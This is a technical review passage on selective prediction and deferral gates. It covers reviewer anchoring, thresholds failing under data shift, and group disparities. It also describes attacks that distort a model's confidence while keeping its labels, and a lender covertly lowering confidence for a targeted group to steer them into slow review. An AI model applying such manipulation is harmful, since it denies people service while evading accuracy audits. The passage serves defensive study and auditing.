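Most deferral studies assume that a person decides a case the same way whether or not a model has deferred it. Bondi and colleagues tested this in 2022 with wildlife-conservation data. Telling people that the model had deferred a case, without revealing its prediction, made their judgements more accurate. The information people receive with a case can therefore change their error rate, and so change which cases are worth deferring.

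Showing reviewers the model's answer can draw them towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Mou and colleagues mention that a record of past accuracy may not capture this bias. If reviewers copy the model's answer in the cases where the model is least reliable, deferral adds work without adding an independent opinion.

Deferral also changes the mix of cases reviewers see. A radiologist who used to read every scan may now see mostly difficult or high-risk ones, and may become quicker to suspect disease or tire sooner. Accuracy measured before deferral began may no longer apply, so the hospital should measure it again on the cases reviewers now receive.

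## What happens under changed data, attack and unequal groups?

A gate that works well on ordinary test data can fail when the data change, when someone tampers with the inputs or the model, or when the model is weak on a particular group of people. Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign because confidence can become misleading while the predicted labels stay the same.

### How a threshold goes out of date

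A threshold set on old data can fail because outputs with the same score are wrong more often than before, or because the score has become worse at ranking outputs by how likely they are to be correct. Suppose hospital A keeps outputs with high or medium confidence, and hospitals B and C adopt the same rule unchanged.

| Confidence | Share of outputs | Error rate, original hospital | Error rate, hospital B | Error rate, hospital C |
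|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| Medium | 20% | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| Low | 20% | 30% | 50% | 18% |
| Kept (high and medium) | 80% | 3.25% | 10% | 18% |

Hospital B can halve its selective risk to 5% by keeping only the high-confidence outputs, which lowers coverage to 60%. Hospital C has the same overall error rate as B, but no threshold helps there because confidence is no longer related to errors, so it needs a different score or a better model. The share of outputs at each confidence level is the same in all three hospitals, so monitoring the scores alone would not reveal either problem. Finding them requires newly labelled cases.

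Rabanser and Papernot measured how changed data affect the accuracy of kept outputs at every coverage. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at several levels of severity. They also tested a tumour classifier on tissue scans from a different hospital than its training data. The gap between actual accuracy and the best possible curve grew as the corruption became more severe, and it also grew on the scans from the other hospital. They conclude that rejection no longer isolates the easy inputs.

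Lower accuracy may explain part of the wider gap, because the gap tends to grow when a model makes more errors, even if its score ranks the outputs equally well. Each set of changed data also has its own curve, so the tests don't show how far a threshold set on the original images would miss its target on the changed data.

### Videos with missing evidence

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) applied the same thresholds before and after reducing the number of video frames given to a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, received up to 18 frames from each short video, answered 300 multiple-choice questions, and output its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. Ortiz then repeated the test with only six frames per video.

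| Frames | Error rate, all answers | Coverage at threshold 0.71 | Selective risk at threshold 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18 | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

The threshold controlled the risk on the ordinary videos and still did so with fewer frames, although coverage fell by 10 points. Removing about two-thirds of the frames lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, as six frames are often enough to answer the question. Average confidence fell by a similar amount, from 0.83 to 0.80, which is appropriate because confidence should match the chance of being right. Ortiz nevertheless considers the result a failure because confidence fell so little. In the paper's example of overconfidence, the model gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70, but the 0.71 threshold would have rejected that answer.

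A test that removed half of each video is better evidence of a problem. Ortiz used the probability of the chosen answer letter as the confidence score. With frames from the whole video, accuracy was 82.4% and average confidence was 0.871. With six frames from the first half, accuracy fell to 77.3%, but confidence fell only to 0.861, so the model was overconfident by about 9 points instead of 5. With the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and confidence was 0.872. Accuracy fell by 11 to 15 questions out of about 300, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but confidence clearly did not fall as much as it should have when evidence was missing.

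### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

A model may need to reject an input because several labels fit it (ambiguity rejection) or because it is unlike the training data (novelty rejection). For a network that reads handwritten digits, a mark halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ambiguous. The network divides its probability between the two digits, so the maximum softmax probability is low and the gate rejects the mark. A capital B is unfamiliar, but the network may call it an 8 with 97% confidence, because the softmax has to divide all the probability among the ten digits and the B looks much more like an 8 than any other digit.

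A score based on distance from the training data can instead flag the B, but it will probably accept the ambiguous mark, which resembles many training examples of both 4s and 9s. This fits the earlier benchmark, where the Mahalanobis score was best at separating normal images from corrupted ones but worst at choosing which normal images to keep.

Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how often they lead to errors. The network is always wrong about the B, but it may read a slightly blurred 7 correctly. A gate that rejects everything unfamiliar discards these correct answers too, so the best balance between the two kinds of score depends on which inputs the system will receive. Ortiz cites 2025 work by Heng and Soh, who found that scores combining distance from the training data with the network's logits were more robust to changed data. In *ShiftGuard*'s tests on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, however,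 adding distance to the softmax score made it worse.

Keeping the two scores separate also helps users decide what to do next. An ambiguous scan may need a second measurement, while an unfamiliar one should go to somebody who might recognise a new disease. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, none of which showed COVID-19.

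### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can defeat a gate without changing the model's answers. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) found that small changes to images can distort a network's confidence while leaving every predicted label the same, so wrong answers can receive higher confidence than right ones. The attack worked against the maximum softmax probability, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SelectiveNet.

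In the worst reordering of the ten predictions used earlier to illustrate the metrics, the three errors move to the top of the ranking. Accuracy is still 70%, but the AURC rises from 0.153 to 0.629, and a gate with 30% coverage keeps only errors. A developer who monitors only accuracy would miss this change, but measuring the selective risk on recent labelled inputs would reveal it.

### Is it easier to detect altered inputs than to classify them?

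An obvious defence is to reject any input that someone has altered. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that this task is equivalent to labelling altered inputs correctly, if we ignore differences in computation and a factor of two in the size of the alteration. Many researchers had assumed that rejection would be easier.

Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly and, for every altered version within distance $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The detector can then serve as part of a classifier that never rejects:

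1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

If the attacker has moved the image by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search always succeeds, because the original image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. The new classifier therefore withstands all changes up to $\epsilon/2$. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

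The reverse construction turns a classifier that withstands alterations up to $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that withstands alterations up to $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it would get a different label.

Tramèr used the result to check the claims for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against alterations of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, when the best known classifier had about 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later defeated many of them. For systems with mathematically proven robustness, the results for classifiers and detectors closely matched the theory.

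The proof leaves several possibilities open:

- A practical detector could exist even if the matching classifier is too slow to use. For a deep network, the search in the second step is generally infeasible.
- Some alterations have no suitable measure of distance. The proof doesn't cover a sticker placed on part of an image, for example, if the size of the alteration is the number of adjoining pixels it covers.
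- A system may be able to afford many rejections. Tramèr counts the rejection of an unaltered image as an error. If a detector rejects 30% of unaltered images but never gives a wrong label, the theorem implies only a classifier with 70% accuracy under attack.

This last point matters most for selective prediction, where low coverage may be an acceptable price for few errors.

### Guarantees for learners that can abstain

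Stronger guarantees are possible when a learner receives a whole batch of new inputs before it rejects any. Goldwasser and colleagues assume the learner has labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs that an attacker may choose freely. Their algorithm first trains a classifier. It then looks for another classifier of the same kind that agrees with the first on the training examples but often disagrees with it on the test inputs. It rejects the test inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-risk strategy is based on the same idea.

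Evaluating inputs as a batch is essential because an attacker who finds one confident error can submit it thousands of times, and a gate that evaluates each input separately will accept every copy. In a batch, the copies stand out as a cluster of inputs on which another plausible rule gives a different output from the classifier.

With enough data, the algorithm in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) keeps wrong outputs for only a small share of test inputs, and would reject only a small share of inputs from the original source. It may still reject many test inputs, because they can look nothing like the training data. But if the probability of any set of inputs differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two sources, the rejection rate on test inputs is at most 10 points higher than on the original source.

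The guarantee requires that some rule in the chosen family label all inputs correctly, both in training and in use. The family must also have a finite VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, the two rates shrink roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, compared with $d/n$ when the data don't change. For $d=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, that is about 1% instead of 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms. If even the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs, the guarantee can't go below the order of $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10%.

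These figures apply to simple rules. Deep networks are so flexible that the same formulas usually give no useful guarantee. In a small experiment with handwritten letters, however, a version of the algorithm trained on lower-case letters was accurate on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) later made the method more practical by giving the first complete and efficient algorithms for several basic families of rules, including those that separate two classes with a flat boundary. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on the method to test whether data have changed in a harmful way.

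*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies prediction on inputs that arrive one at a time, where an attacker can insert any number of extra inputs. Every wrong label counts as a mistake, but abstaining carries a penalty only on ordinary inputs. The learner is never told which inputs the attacker inserted. In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues work out how well a learner can do in this setting.

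The number of mistakes and abstentions depends heavily on whether the learner is given the distribution of the ordinary inputs. If it is, then for a million inputs and $d=10$, one method makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on an average of at most two ordinary inputs. If it isn't, and the attacker has to choose the inserted inputs in advance, reducing mistakes increases abstentions on ordinary inputs, and vice versa. The product of the two numbers is then on the order of $d$ times the number of inputs, or 10 million here. For instance, a learner might make 1,000 mistakes and abstain on 10,000 ordinary inputs. Blanchard and colleagues prove that for some families of rules no method can do better, apart from constant factors.

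### Uncertainty as an excuse to refuse service

A system's operator may also abuse it. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender lowers the model's confidence for these people, so the gate sends them to a slow and demanding review. The model still predicts the same outcomes, so an audit of its accuracy does not reveal the change.

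They showed this is feasible by training models to be less confident about a chosen group while still giving the right answers. The table shows three of their five tests. The last column gives the calibration error within the confidence range that the training moved the group into.

| Prediction | Targeted group | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after | Error in the targeted range |
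|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |

The proposed audit looks for groups of predictions with low confidence but high accuracy. The auditor runs the model on labelled reference cases, sorts the predictions by confidence, and checks whether confidence and accuracy are close enough in every confidence range. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, lets the lender prove that the scores come from its real model without revealing the model. The proof took 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model and 333 seconds for the face model, so auditing 1,000 faces would take almost four days.

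The audit works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group. A poor result doesn't prove bad intent, since models that no one has manipulated can also be badly calibrated. The face model had a higher overall calibration error before manipulation than the loan model had after manipulation, so auditors can't use the same limit for every system.

A lender could also pass the audit by neglecting a group. If it collects too little information about some applicants, the model's uncertainty about them is genuine and its confidence can be perfectly calibrated, but the gate would still send them all to the slow review. Auditors also need to check how often the system rejects people from each group and what happens to them afterwards. Rabanser and Papernot recommend that operators document how they handle such cases.

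Outsiders can also exploit a gate by making the system reject many inputs, which leaves users without answers or overloads the human reviewers. Rabanser and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lorenz and colleagues showing that this attack is possible.

### When the average improves and a group loses

A gate can unintentionally harm a group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It can then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients matter most, because their condition may be undiagnosed and untreated.

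Suppose a hospital tests such a network on 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show fluid but no tube, and then raises the confidence threshold.

| Patients | Accuracy with all outputs kept | Outputs kept by the stricter gate | Accuracy of kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid but no tube | 40 of 100 (40%) | 50 | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Everyone else | 855 of 900 (95%) | 700 | 693 of 700 (99%) |
| Total | 895 of 1,000 (89.5%) | 750 | 708 of 750 (94.4%) |

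Average accuracy rises by 5 points, but the patients with untreated fluid are less likely to get a result, and accuracy for them falls by 10 points. If the gate had removed the same numbers of right and wrong answers without favouring either group, accuracy for these patients would have risen to about 57%.

Unequal groups also make the threshold less reliable when the data change. At a hospital where 30% of the patients had fluid but no tube, the accuracy of the kept outputs would be 84% instead of 94%, even if the network did exactly as well within each group.

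Jones and colleagues tested five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as coverage fell. Accuracy for the group that started lowest (the weakest group) fell on one dataset, rose and fell on three, and rose slowly on the fifth, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Halving the coverage there raised the weakest group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next weakest group's from 77% to 95%. On every dataset, the weakest group did worse than it would have if the gate had removed the same numbers of right and wrong answers overall, but without regard to group. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to the maximum softmax probability.

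They explain the pattern with the margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative when the model is wrong. Confidence is rescaled so that a coin-flip guess between two labels scores zero. A gate with threshold $\tau$ keeps right answers with margins above $\tau$ and wrong answers with margins below $-\tau$. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the model is right for 31% of the group. With a threshold of 1, the gate keeps right answers for 6.7% of the group and wrong answers for 30.9%, so accuracy on the kept answers falls to 18%. For a group with an average margin of +0.5, the same threshold raises accuracy from 69% to 82%.

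"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" proves that when a group's margins follow a bell curve or one of many other symmetric distributions, a stricter threshold raises the model's accuracy on that group if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Real margins are often lopsided. On two of the paper's datasets, the model started above 50% accuracy on the weakest group but made many confident errors, and its accuracy on that group sometimes fell as the threshold became stricter.

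The hospital in the X-ray example needs a better model for patients with untreated fluid. Setting a separate threshold for each group wouldn't solve the problem, because a stricter threshold makes these patients' results worse. Jones and colleagues tried training models to minimize the highest loss of any group instead of the average loss. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any rejection, and the weakest group's accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires group labels for the training examples, but not for new inputs.

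Goldwasser and colleagues warn against relying on rejection when the training data leave out some of the people a system will serve. For example, commercial systems that guess gender from photographs have been very inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. A gate might avoid some of these errors by rejecting dark-skinned people more often, but that could harm them too. The researchers recommend collecting more diverse training data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

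Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting results separately for sensitive groups. Separate reporting requires many labelled cases from each group. If a gate keeps 50 outputs from a small group and all 50 are right, the 95% upper bound on the group's selective risk is still 5.8%.
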